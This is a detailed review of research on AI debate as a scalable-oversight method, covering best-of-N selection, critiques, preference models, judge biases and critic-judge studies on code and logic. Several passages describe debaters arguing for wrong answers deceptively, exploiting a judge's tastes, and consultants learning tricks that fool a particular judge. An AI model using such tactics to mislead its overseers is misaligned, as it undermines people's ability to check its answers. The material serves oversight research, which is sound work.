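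Sampling may have improved the evidence as well as the rhetoric. The quote checker ran before the scoring model read the candidates, so the scoring model could favor arguments with verified quotes. Enhanced versions used more verified quotes on average than their base model, and this held for every base model that had them. A debater with the correct answer usually has more good quotes to choose from, so this selection should help the correct side more. The same benefit might not appear on tasks where evidence is harder to check.

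Kenton and colleagues got a less encouraging result from a similar comparison. Choosing the best of four arguments raised the debater's rating but did not significantly improve judge accuracy. They considered this a mildly negative sign, since best-of-N is meant to stand in for training. But they chose from four candidates rather than 16 and had the debater model do the choosing, whereas Khan and colleagues used the same model for scoring and judging.

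The more recent *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also suggests that knowledge matters. It tested debates on code and logic problems, in which a critic attacks a proposed answer. Debate helped more than consultancy when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In two of the pairings, the critic classified answers about as well as the judge and debate had no effect, so a critic that knows no more than the judge is probably of little use, even if it is articulate.

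Honesty training is another possible explanation for the correct-side advantage, since debaters assigned a wrong answer often conceded even when instructed not to. When Khan and colleagues gave the wrong-side debater tips on deception, judge accuracy improved, usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. They therefore gave both sides the same instructions and chose wrong answers plausible enough to make concessions less common.

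If the stronger models had also learned to be more honest, their advantage when arguing for the correct answer could be larger just because they were more reluctant to argue for falsehoods. The advantage might then disappear in models that are willing to deceive. Khan and colleagues mention honesty training as a limitation. Kenton and colleagues do too, and they suggest repeating the experiments with models trained only to be helpful.

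The consultant results count somewhat against this explanation. The same kinds of models, with the same sampling method, became relatively better at defending wrong answers when they had no opponent. So they had room to improve at deception, and sampling produced some of that improvement. In debate, the correct side's advantage still grew, which suggests that the opponent made a difference.

### Arguing for what the debater believes

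On QuALITY, a debater that has read the story can usually identify the correct answer, so it is hard to tell whether debaters are more persuasive when they defend the truth or when they defend what they believe. The difference matters because a future debater could believe a wrong answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied belief separately by using questions with no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question five times, then reworded it and asked again. They counted a model's stance as a belief if it stayed the same. All four models had consistent views on 145 of the original 300 questions. The models then debated these questions before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

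All four debaters had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have favored those arguments because it shared the debaters' beliefs. When the debaters wrote simultaneously, average agreement among the judge's verdicts on the same question was 84.5%, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues could not rule out this explanation because they did not measure the judge's own views. They also could not measure the judge's accuracy, because the questions had no correct answers.

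An experiment by Kenton and colleagues fits the idea that belief makes a model more convincing. They looked at consultancies in which the consultant happened to defend the answer it would have given on its own. When that answer was wrong, judges did worse than with wrong-side consultants in general. Kenton and colleagues think this was because the questions were harder than average, but sincere belief may also have made the consultants more persuasive. In debates where one side sincerely defended a wrong answer, judges were much more likely to notice the error.

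An Elo rating measures a debater's success with a particular judge, which may or may not reflect sound reasoning. Carro and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare individual arguments by the same debater. It rated the arguments that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant, even though they won fewer debates. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) studied 192 debates involving people and language models on a British political topic. Human raters found the models most persuasive, but the models did much worse when a program picked the winners by formal rules of argument, while people remained competitive.

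The tournaments also put limited pressure on the judge, because the "more persuasive" debaters had not been trained against it, which surprised some readers. The QuALITY team replied that best-of-N is a reasonable approximation of a moderate amount of reinforcement learning, but agreed that real training would push debaters much harder and produce a wider range of ratings. They also said they would not be surprised if human debaters who knew they were facing an AI judge found strange strategies that broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy.

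## Few-shot prompting, fine-tuning and the choice of preference model

Best-of-N sampling is one of several ways to make a given model more persuasive. In smaller experiments alongside their tournament, Khan and colleagues also showed debaters examples of earlier debates and fine-tuned a model on arguments written by people. In another experiment, they replaced the preference model that scores candidate arguments in best-of-N sampling. The judge's accuracy fell, even though the judge and the debaters' base models stayed the same.

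### Examples and instructions

Khan and colleagues tested few-shot prompting by placing transcripts of finished debates at the start of the debater's prompt. They labelled the winner and loser to show the model which one to imitate, and included wins for both correct and incorrect answers. They then ran a small tournament between plain Claude 2.1, versions with 8 and 32 examples, and a version that used best-of-8 sampling. Eight examples raised the Elo rating slightly above the plain model's, but 32 lowered it below. Best-of-8 sampling did far better than either few-shot version, so the team left few-shot prompting out of the main tournament.

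This may be partly because the example transcripts did not include the stories, so they showed what a winning argument looks like but not how the debater found good quotes in thousands of words of text. Debaters were weak at finding quotes, and in the trials with people, the correct side's poor choice of quotes contributed to two thirds of the wrong verdicts in debates.

Advice on how to plan an argument was more useful. The debaters had a private scratchpad with different instructions for each round. They were told to first give the judge some context about the story, then attack the opponent's argument, then answer the opponent's criticism. Without this advice, debaters often repeated themselves. The scratchpad clearly raised the ratings of both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Claude 2.1 also improved when its prompt included a message, written as if by the model, that restated the answer it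 had to defend. This helped mainly because the model conceded less often. A judge can tell from a concession which answer is wrong, so conceding less often can raise a debater's Elo rating while making the judge less accurate.

### Fine-tuning on human debates

Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 1,063 arguments made by the winners of debates between people. The fine-tuning service accepted only about 4,000 tokens at a time, but the stories averaged about 7,000, so the team cut each story down to the passages around the quotes that the human debaters had used. This reduced the average length to 2,800 tokens. They tested the fine-tuned model on questions about magazine articles from *Slate*, which were short enough to fit. It was rated above the ordinary GPT-3.5-Turbo but below Claude 2.0.

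The shortened stories probably limited what the model could learn. Most of the text it saw in training was near a quote that someone had already chosen, so it had little practice at searching a long story for evidence. Khan and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model could not follow complicated instructions or produce compelling debates. They thought a stronger model that could process whole stories might do better.

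Both experiments used AI judges to compute Elo ratings. These ratings measure how convincing the debaters were to a model, but not whether few-shot examples or fine-tuning would help people reach the right answer.

Later work by NYU's Alignment Research Group filled part of this gap. Its preliminary write-up describes fine-tuning two open models, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B. Before fine-tuning, both were long-winded and vague, and argued like high-school debaters, with openings such as "Good morning, judge". Training on only 102 transcripts of human debates made them briefer, more combative and better at using evidence. The models also picked up the human debaters' slang, but used it less when the group added transcripts from Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo debaters. Mixtral won more debates when trained on this larger set of 969 transcripts.

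The NYU group also measured judge accuracy, using a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Accuracy rose with the debaters' skill, which varied with the base model, the fine-tuning data, best-of-N sampling and a further stage of training. But it also rose in the comparison conditions, which used models trained to argue without an opponent. Each debater gave only one speech in the debates, so neither could reply to the other. The gain may therefore have come from better speeches rather than from debate itself.

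The group's full study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B that could process whole stories. The
training data included 2,574 speeches, 564 by people and 2,010 by GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 sampling, and 1,716 ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. Further training then raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points over the fine-tuned model, so the comparison does not measure what fine-tuning itself contributed.

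The judges in these studies were models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used human judges and a much newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5, but the debaters were given only instructions, with no special training. It therefore tests whether debate helps people, but not whether fine-tuning the debaters makes debate more helpful.

### How best-of-N sampling picks an argument

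Khan and colleagues repeated this procedure for each debater in each round:

1. The debater writes more drafts than it needs, three for each one that will compete. The program prefers drafts of 70 to 150 words and shortens others if there are too few. Best-of-16 therefore starts with 48 drafts.
2. The quote checker marks each quotation in the remaining drafts as verified or unverified.
3. The program adds each draft to a separate copy of the debate so far. The opponent is writing at the same time, so a dummy reply, which only insists that the opponent is right, stands in for its real argument.
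4. The preference model, which has not read the story, chooses between answers A and B. The program reads the log probability of the debater's assigned answer, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. A value of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean lower probabilities.
5. The draft with the highest log probability goes into the debate. The others are thrown away.

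One example uses a story in which a man named Gorb claims to be an alien, and the narrator, Corrigan, suspects a scam. Two drafts argue that Corrigan does not admire Gorb. The preference model gave the first a log probability of −0.00015 (a probability of about 99.98%) and the second −0.048 (about 95.4%). The program would keep the first draft because its score is higher.

Both scores are very high, probably because the dummy reply contains no evidence. Scoring the first round is therefore close to scoring a consultancy, and the preference model could give a high score to a misleading argument that a real opponent would easily refute. Later rounds are more realistic because the preference model's input includes what the opponent said earlier.

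NYU's Alignment Research Group addressed this problem by generating two practice speeches for the opponent and scoring each draft against both. With 16 drafts, this takes 32 comparisons instead of 16. A draft that wins only when nobody argues back should score worse, as long as the practice speeches resemble what the real opponent will say. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that uses best-of-N sampling as a lower-compute substitute for training, went further by selecting the strongest replies.

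Arcadia Alignment also uses a formula for how strongly the method selects. Suppose there is a pool of N arguments, ranked from 1 for the worst to N for the best. Best-of-n draws n of them at random, allowing repeats, and keeps the best one drawn. The chance that it keeps the argument with rank r is:

chance of keeping rank r = (r ÷ N)^n − ((r − 1) ÷ N)^n

The chance that no draw ranks above r is (r ÷ N)^n. Subtracting ((r − 1) ÷ N)^n removes the cases in which every draw ranks below r.

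With a pool of 10 arguments and 4 draws, the chance of keeping the best argument is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The second-best argument has a 25% chance, and the five worst have a combined chance of 6%. A single random draw would find the best argument 10% of the time, compared with 81% for 16 draws and 97% for 32. The formula lets researchers generate one large pool and calculate the results for many values of n without sampling again for each one.

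Extra samples in best-of-n help less and less. On average, the top-ranked of n arguments drawn from a large pool ranks above about n ÷ (n + 1) of the pool, which is 80% for 4 draws, 94% for 16 and 97% for 32. Khan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4-Turbo's gains leveled off after best-of-16 because its drafts were too varied, but diminishing returns may be enough to explain this.

### Revising an argument instead of choosing one

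Best-of-N sampling can only choose from what the debater has already written. In critique-and-refinement, a critic looks for problems in a draft, such as repeated or unverified quotes and missed evidence, and the debater then revises it.

The method needed a lot of adjustment. When the critic made five points, debaters tried to address all of them and ignored the word limit, so Khan and colleagues allowed only two. Debaters defending a wrong answer sometimes conceded when they received criticism they could not answer. They were also more likely to mention the critique in their arguments, which could have revealed to the judge which side was wrong, so the team discarded drafts that mentioned it.

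The methods can be compared using the same number of model calls. Combining best-of-4 sampling with 8 critiques takes 16 calls: 4 drafts, 8 critiques and 4 revisions. Best-of-16 also takes 16, not counting drafts discarded for length. The table shows how debaters using each method ranked among the 20 in the tournament. GPT-4-Turbo was the preference model for all of them, and each judge read the same debates.

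| Debater | Rank with GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Rank with Claude 2.1 as judge | Rank with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 4 with 8 critiques | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude 2.1, best of 16 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 2.1, best of 4 with 8 critiques | 7 | 6 | 5 |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, best-of-16 was better for both debaters. With the other judges, it was better for the GPT-4-Turbo debater but slightly worse for the Claude 2.1 debater. The winner of one direct match also depended on the judge. Claude 2.1 with best-of-8 sampling beat the version with critiques 51% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo judged, but only 47% of the time when Claude 2.1 judged and 44% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged.

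Some of best-of-N sampling's lead therefore seems to have come from using the same model as both preference model and judge. Khan and colleagues say this is probably why the other judges favored Claude 2.1's best-of-N versions less.

### Changing the preference model

To test this more directly, Khan and colleagues repeated the best-of-N and critique experiments with GPT-4-Base as the preference model. This is GPT-4 before the training that turns it into an assistant. GPT-4-Turbo was still the judge, but its accuracy in self-play debates was lower than in the earlier experiments and rose less as N increased.

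Khan and colleagues think this happened because the two models have different preferences, so the argument GPT-4-Base ranks highest may not be the one GPT-4-Turbo rates most convincing. The tournament rankings support this only indirectly. They show that AI judges can disagree about which debaters are persuasive, but GPT-4-Base was not one of those judges.

GPT-4-Base also had a strong position bias, and always chose answer A when the team tried it as a judge. On its own, this bias is a weak explanation, because all of a debater's drafts are in the same position when the preference model compares them. A constant preference for A would raise or lower all their scores together and leave their order unchanged. The bias would matter only if it made the scores depend less on the arguments.

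Khan and colleagues found a weaker relationship between debaters' Elo ratings and accuracy when GPT-4-Base chose the arguments. But the ratings came from the original tournament, where GPT-4-Turbo had chosen the arguments. Debaters using GPT-4-Base were probably less persuasive to the judge than their old ratings implied, which could make the relationship look weaker than it was. The old ratings cannot explain the drop in accuracy itself, because the team measured that directly. A new tournament with GPT-4-Base as the preference model would show whether the debaters had become less persuasive, or whether equally persuasive debaters had become less helpful.

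GPT-4-Base may also have been worse at recognizing good evidence. Even GPT-4-Turbo gave as much weight to unverified quotes as to verified ones until the team wrote stricter instructions, and a model without training as an assistant may be less likely to follow such instructions. The experiment changed the preference model's preferences and ability at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects. But a mismatch between the preference model and the judge does not always prevent improvement. When Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged debates whose arguments GPT-4-Turbo had selected, the judges' accuracy still rose with the debaters' ratings.

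### The risk of matching the judge

Khan and colleagues used the judge as the preference model in their main experiments because this gave the largest gains in both Elo rating and judge accuracy. But debaters then choose the arguments that this particular judge rates highest, including those it rates highly because of its own errors.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how matching the preference model to the judge could help or harm. Suppose an argument's appeal to the judge is the strength of its evidence plus how well it suits the judge's taste. Both vary independently between drafts, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the correct side's evidence is 1 point stronger on average. Each debater writes 16 drafts and uses the one the preference model scores highest. A matched model scores drafts exactly as the judge would, while a mismatched one scores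 evidence the same way but scores taste by unrelated criteria.

| Invented case | Accuracy without selection | Accuracy with matched preference model | Accuracy with mismatched preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste matters equally on both sides | 69% | 82% | 71% |
| Taste varies twice as much on the wrong side | 65% | 39% | 72% |

When the judge's taste matters equally on both sides, the matched preference model raises accuracy by 13 points, although the judge is no better at weighing evidence. Accuracy rises because the debater with the correct answer is less likely to submit a draft that this judge dislikes, so chance affects fewer outcomes. The mismatched model cannot screen out those drafts, and accuracy barely rises. This pattern resembles Khan and colleagues' result, without assuming that GPT-4-Base is worse at recognizing evidence.

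The outcome reverses if wrong answers offer more ways to exploit the judge's taste. (In that row, the mismatched model's tastes also vary twice as much for wrong answers.) The matched model then selects arguments that exploit the judge, and accuracy falls below chance. The mismatched model does not capture the judge's weaknesses, so it mostly helps by selecting for evidence.

Khan and colleagues' debates look more like the first case, since matched selection raised accuracy. But they found that GPT-4-Turbo's scores varied more between drafts for the wrong answer than for the correct one. They point out that best-of-N sampling can discard the many poor arguments on the wrong side. The wrong side therefore has more to gain from selection. Part of the difference in variation may only reflect a ceiling, because probabilities already close to 100% have little room to vary.

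Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that well-tuned best-of-N sampling is an optimal way to achieve a high win rate in pairwise comparisons if the original model and the scoring model are good enough. It can still exploit the scoring model's mistakes, though they also propose a variant that provably avoids this. Arcadia Alignment found that choosing among as few as ten answers could exploit a judge on some coding tasks without a critic. Kenton and colleagues (2026) think that under the much stronger pressure of reinforcement learning, exploiting the judge is probably the default result unless the rules restrict the debaters.

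An opponent may make the judge's tastes harder to exploit. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters and consultants against one judge, then measured their win rates with another, an ordinary GPT-4o. The correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained against. The debaters' skills carried over much better, but both judges were versions of GPT-4 and could share some weaknesses.

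Checking the results with a different judge model is useful even when the preference model matches the judge. If a debater's win rate rises with the matched judge but not with others, the debater has probably learned that judge's preferences. If it rises with all of them, the debater may have become more informative or may have found an error that all the judges make, and telling these apart requires questions with known answers.

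### Pilot rounds with human judges

People provide another check, because no model shares their tastes exactly. Before their main human experiment, Khan and colleagues ran seven pilot rounds in November and December 2023. They used three different preference models over the course of the pilots and the main experiment. These are the rounds in which they first used each one, together with an initial round without any selection:

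| Round | Questions | Debater | Selection | Preference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | GPT-4-32k | None | None |
| 2 | 16 | GPT-4-Turbo | Best of 4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct |
| 5 | 32 | GPT-4-Turbo | Best of 4 | GPT-4-Base |
| Main experiment | 47 | GPT-4-Turbo | Best of 16 | GPT-4-Turbo |

When people judged debates without asking their own questions, their accuracy was always between 86% and 92%. Taken at face value, this means the choice of preference model made little difference to their accuracy. It also gives no sign that selection helped, since accuracy was already in this range in the first round.

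The team did not design the rounds to test this, however, and changed the instructions, the number of drafts and the word limits along with the preference model. They also needed new questions each time, because people remember the stories. In a round with 16 questions, replacing one that every judge gets right with one that every judge gets wrong would lower accuracy by about 6 points, as much as the gap between the best and worst rounds. With accuracy already near 90%, a modest benefit from better selection would also be hard to see.

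Human judges were less accurate with weaker debaters than in any of the rounds with GPT-4 debaters. In January 2024, Khan and colleagues ran a round with Claude 2.1, using the best of 4 arguments, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, using the best of 16. GPT-4-Turbo selected the arguments, but this evidently did not make up for the weaker base models. The two debaters produced very similar results with human judges, although their Elo ratings from AI judges differed by 139 points. The researchers take this as a sign that people and AI judges find different things persuasive.

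## Changing the judge model

Different judges can reach different verdicts on the same transcript. Khan and colleagues measured this by giving several AI judges the same debates on 400 QuALITY questions, so any difference in accuracy came from the judge. The debaters were always copies of GPT-4-Turbo, and each argument was the best of 16 candidates.

Stronger judges were more accurate than weaker ones with debate, but hardly more accurate with consultancy. A more capable judge can probably weigh two opposing cases better, but it cannot recover quotes that a lone consultant leaves out.

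Khan and colleagues also had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the tournament matches that GPT-4-Turbo had judged. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of the three for every debater, and debaters' ratings were further apart under stronger judges. A weak judge can make debaters look more alike than they are. Suppose a good judge picks the better of two debaters 80% of the time, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 241 points. If a weaker judge agrees with the good one on half the questions and guesses at random on the rest, it picks the better debater only 65% of the time, and the gap shrinks to about 108 points.

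The difference between judges grew in longer debates. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell considerably after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed high for up to six rounds. Even so, AI judges did best after one or two rounds. Letting GPT-4-Turbo question the debaters lowered every judge's accuracy.

### Judges with and without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared four judges on their nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. Debate beat consultancy overall, but its advantage over an unaided judge depended on both the task and the judge:

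| Judge | Debate compared with no help, hidden text | Debate compared with no help, no hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the hidden-text tasks, all four judges did best when they could read the text themselves, even the weakest, Gemma 7B.

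When there was no hidden text, debate could help only a judge that was strong enough to follow it but weak enough to need it. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit much from the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the same model as the debaters, so the debaters had no information that it lacked. The two judges of intermediate strength are the most informative about oversight. Only GPT-3.5 showed a significant gain (p = 0.037), which is modest evidence given how many comparisons the study made.

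Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training puts debate at a disadvantage. Developers train and test models mostly on direct questions, so judging a debate is a less familiar task. Fine-tuning judges on debates might therefore help, and other researchers have since trained judges alongside the debaters.

A better judge would not prevent every error. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on TruthfulQA that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, and attributed one error to the judge's logic and two to its inattention. In six cases the question was ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer had chosen an interpretation that supported its answer. In two others the debater with the correct answer argued poorly, and the last question could not be settled without outside information.

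When the stronger model defended the answer it would have given by itself, adding an opponent led the judge to reject more of the model's wrong answers but also more of its right ones. The model was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, so each point of accuracy lost on its right answers cancelled about seven points gained on its wrong ones. This explains how overall accuracy on these tasks could be higher without an opponent.

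### Biases of AI judges

Khan and colleagues measured the preference for long arguments by telling debaters to write roughly 100, 200 or 300 words. Ratings from GPT-4-Turbo rose with length. Without a word limit, a new method could seem to improve debaters when it only made them wordier.

Position bias was largest in GPT-3.5-Turbo. In debates, GPT-4-Turbo's bias was about as small as human judges'. Kenton and colleagues found that position bias was often stronger in debate than in other formats, but judging every question in both orders did not significantly change average accuracy. They concluded that randomizing the order is enough. Randomizing works for an average over many questions, but position can still decide an individual verdict, which matters more if each verdict is used as a training reward.

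AI judges were also overconfident, whereas human judges of the same debates were underconfident. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in one answer, then chose the other with similar confidence when Khan and colleagues swapped the order of the answers. Such a judge's high confidence is a poor guide to which of its verdicts people can trust.

Judges sometimes trusted unverified quotes too, but Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign that they favored debaters built on their own base model.

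### Voting, examples and fine-tuning

Having GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate three times and taking the majority verdict raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points. This removed 19% of its errors, which implies that its accuracy with a single verdict was about 79%. If the three verdicts had been independent, accuracy would have risen to about 89%, so the judge evidently repeated many of its mistakes. More than three votes brought no further gain. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a percentage point.

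Khan and colleagues also tried putting finished debates, with their correct answers, at the start of the judge's prompt. Two to four examples helped the stronger judges, with GPT-4-Turbo gaining 6 points, but made GPT-3.5-Turbo worse. Beyond four examples, accuracy levelled off or fell. Debates that human judges had got wrong worked no better as examples than debates chosen at random.

These gains may not carry over to other models and tasks. Kenton and colleagues gave their judges six examples and saw no significant improvement. Asking judges to reason before answering either made no significant difference or reduced accuracy. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may rely on its own reasoning and disregard better reasoning from the debaters.

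Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge on 569 examples from debates between people. Training it to give only the letter of the correct answer raised its accuracy to about that of Claude 2.1 without examples, but training it to reproduce the human judges' reasoning made it a worse judge. They think imitating people's reasoning kept the model from learning a way of deliberating that suited it. Newer models with extensive training in reasoning might respond differently.

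*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used debates to train a weak model that then supervised a stronger one. The procedure had three steps:

1. Two copies of Qwen-14B debated whether a proposed answer was correct.
2. Four copies of the smaller Qwen-7B learned from these questions, each with a different debate transcript and the true label attached.
3. The four small models labelled new questions, and Qwen-14B learned from the average of their labels.

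On science questions, the resulting Qwen-14B scored 92.6%, compared with 91.5% after training on labels from a small model that had seen no debates. Training on the true labels gave 93.4%. Debate also led to higher scores than consultancy on all four datasets.

The gains were small, however, and most of the improvement on science questions came from using several debates. With only one small model and one debate per question, the score was 91.7%. On a dataset of human preferences between answers, the method recovered 70% of the performance gap, but accuracy rose only from 48.8% to 50.2%, and guessing gives 50%. This result is therefore weak evidence that debate improves supervision.

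### When the critic is better than the judge

In May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested newer models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out the rule that turns one colored grid into another. They checked the programs with hidden tests and the puzzle answers by exact match with the target grid.

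A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic chose whether to agree with it. Both then argued for their positions over two rounds, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended the same solution without a critic. Unlike the consultants in earlier studies, the proposer never had to defend an answer it had not chosen.

Most proposed solutions were correct, so a judge could get a respectable accuracy by approving everything. The team therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. Each group gets its own F1 score:

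F1 = 2 × solutions the judge correctly puts in the group ÷ (all solutions the judge puts in the group + all solutions that belong there)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. Suppose 61 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100. Its F1 is 2 × 61 ÷ (100 + 61), or about 0.76, for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones. Its macro-F1 is therefore 0.38, or 38 points out of 100, although its accuracy is 61%.

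The table shows how often each model could solve the problems alone and how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1 over consultancy. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, based on a review of transcripts.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Solved alone: debater, judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
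| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

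In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making the judge reject many more correct ones. This is valuable in training because approving a wrong solution rewards bad reasoning.

The team gives two conditions for debate to help: the critic classifies solutions better than the unaided judge, and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped and failed in the other two. In all five pairings, a model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone was not enough.

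Five pairings are too few to show which condition matters more. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones and included both logic pairings, so general ability or the type of task could explain part of the pattern. The study was too small to rule out gains of up to about 3 to 5 points in the two unsuccessful pairings.

### The same debates with a stronger judge

The team tested the first condition more directly by replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, and keeping the transcripts. They also tried a simpler prompt, without instructions to distrust the proposer and construct an independent check. These are the judges' macro-F1 scores on the programming problems:

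| Judge and prompt | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| 35B, simpler | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| 122B, original | 80.1 | 80.5 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| 122B, simpler | 78.8 | 82.0 | 84.6 | 83.9 |

With the original prompt, the stronger judge reduced debate's lead over consultancy from 14.0 points to 3.3. The lead shrank because the stronger judge had less need of a critic, not because debate got worse. With the smaller judge, the simpler prompt alone reduced the lead to 7.3 points, which the team considers the more reliable estimate for this pairing. The original prompt had made the smaller judge too suspicious, and it sometimes made up counterexamples that contained arithmetic mistakes.

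The gpt-oss judge, however, scored lower with the simpler prompt in every format, partly because it more often failed to give its verdict in a readable form.

Full debate did no better than a single critique. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict in both formats 94% to 99% of the time. Hearing two independent consultants, with no critic, did not significantly help the 35B judge and lowered the smallest judge's macro-F1 by 5.6 points. For labelling a single answer, one critique is therefore the better choice because it takes less computation than a full debate. These results do not settle whether rebuttals are useful in training, where a critic may need an opponent to expose its false objections.

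### Objections to the metric and the critic's role

In June 2026 Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge*, added olympiad-style mathematics problems. Debate beat consultancy significantly in two of three pairings, but the judge's score with the solution alone changes how this looks:

| Debaters and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
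|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Consultancy made all three judges worse, mostly by making them agree too readily. Only the first judge did better with debate than with the solution alone. For the gpt-oss judge, debate merely avoided the harm consultancy caused. The earlier gains on code and logic are more convincing because those judges also did much better with debate than with the solution alone.

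A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 could favor debate unfairly, because it gives higher scores to judges who approve and reject in more equal proportions. For example, if half the solutions are correct, a judge guessing at random has a macro-F1 of 50 when it approves half of them but about 40 when it approves 90%.

Elasky and colleagues accepted the point and calculated how much it mattered. On the programming problems with the larger Qwen pairing, random judges with the same approval rates would have differed by about 1 point, compared with the actual 14. Ordinary accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points on these problems and by about 11 points in each logic pairing. On mathematics, the two significant gains in accuracy were smaller, at 2.5 and 5.0 points. The improvement is therefore not an artifact of the metric, although it looks larger on the metric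 than in accuracy.

The same reader also objected that a critic that chooses its own side is more like an assistant to the grader than an opponent. Scalable oversight has to work when a model is trying to mislead the judge, and this critic was given no reason to do that. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format was not adversarial and said they wanted to test both adversarial and non-adversarial formats under training. They had let the critic choose its side to make the comparison with the consultant fair, since the consultant also chooses its answer.

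This objection is more serious than the one about the metric. In the successful code and logic pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's own, as it would be if the judge mostly adopted the critic's opinion. The 35B judge classified about 88% of programming solutions correctly when the critic was right, but 47% when the critic was wrong. Critics were probably wrong more often on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues think much of the judge's behavior was likely rubber-stamping, even though its transcripts contained checks. A dishonest critic might therefore do considerable harm.

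Another reader pointed out that the critic and judge always came from the same model family, so they may have had the same blind spots. Elasky and colleagues thought this was likely and planned to test critics and judges from different families.

Incorrect labels can also distort these comparisons. In an earlier experiment by the team on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, judges approved 90% of the solutions labeled wrong when they saw a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The team traced this to faulty tests and unclear instructions. One task asked for a series of dates including both endpoints. January 1 to January 10 makes ten dates, but the test's answer was nine. Both debaters gave ten and the judge approved, which the benchmark counted as an error.

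### Checking a few claims can backfire

Even a judge that checks claims may check the wrong ones. A small experiment in April 2026 used debates about three invented continents. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B had read the descriptions and argued for opposite answers. The judge had not read them but could ask another copy of the model whether the text supported particular claims. These are the shares of debates that the dishonest side won:

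| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

Both judges did worse when they asked a few questions than when they asked none. The larger judge's new mistakes came mostly from misleading answers. For example, it asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, so the checker answered no, which made an honest debater look unreliable. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest side and then accepted that side's whole argument.

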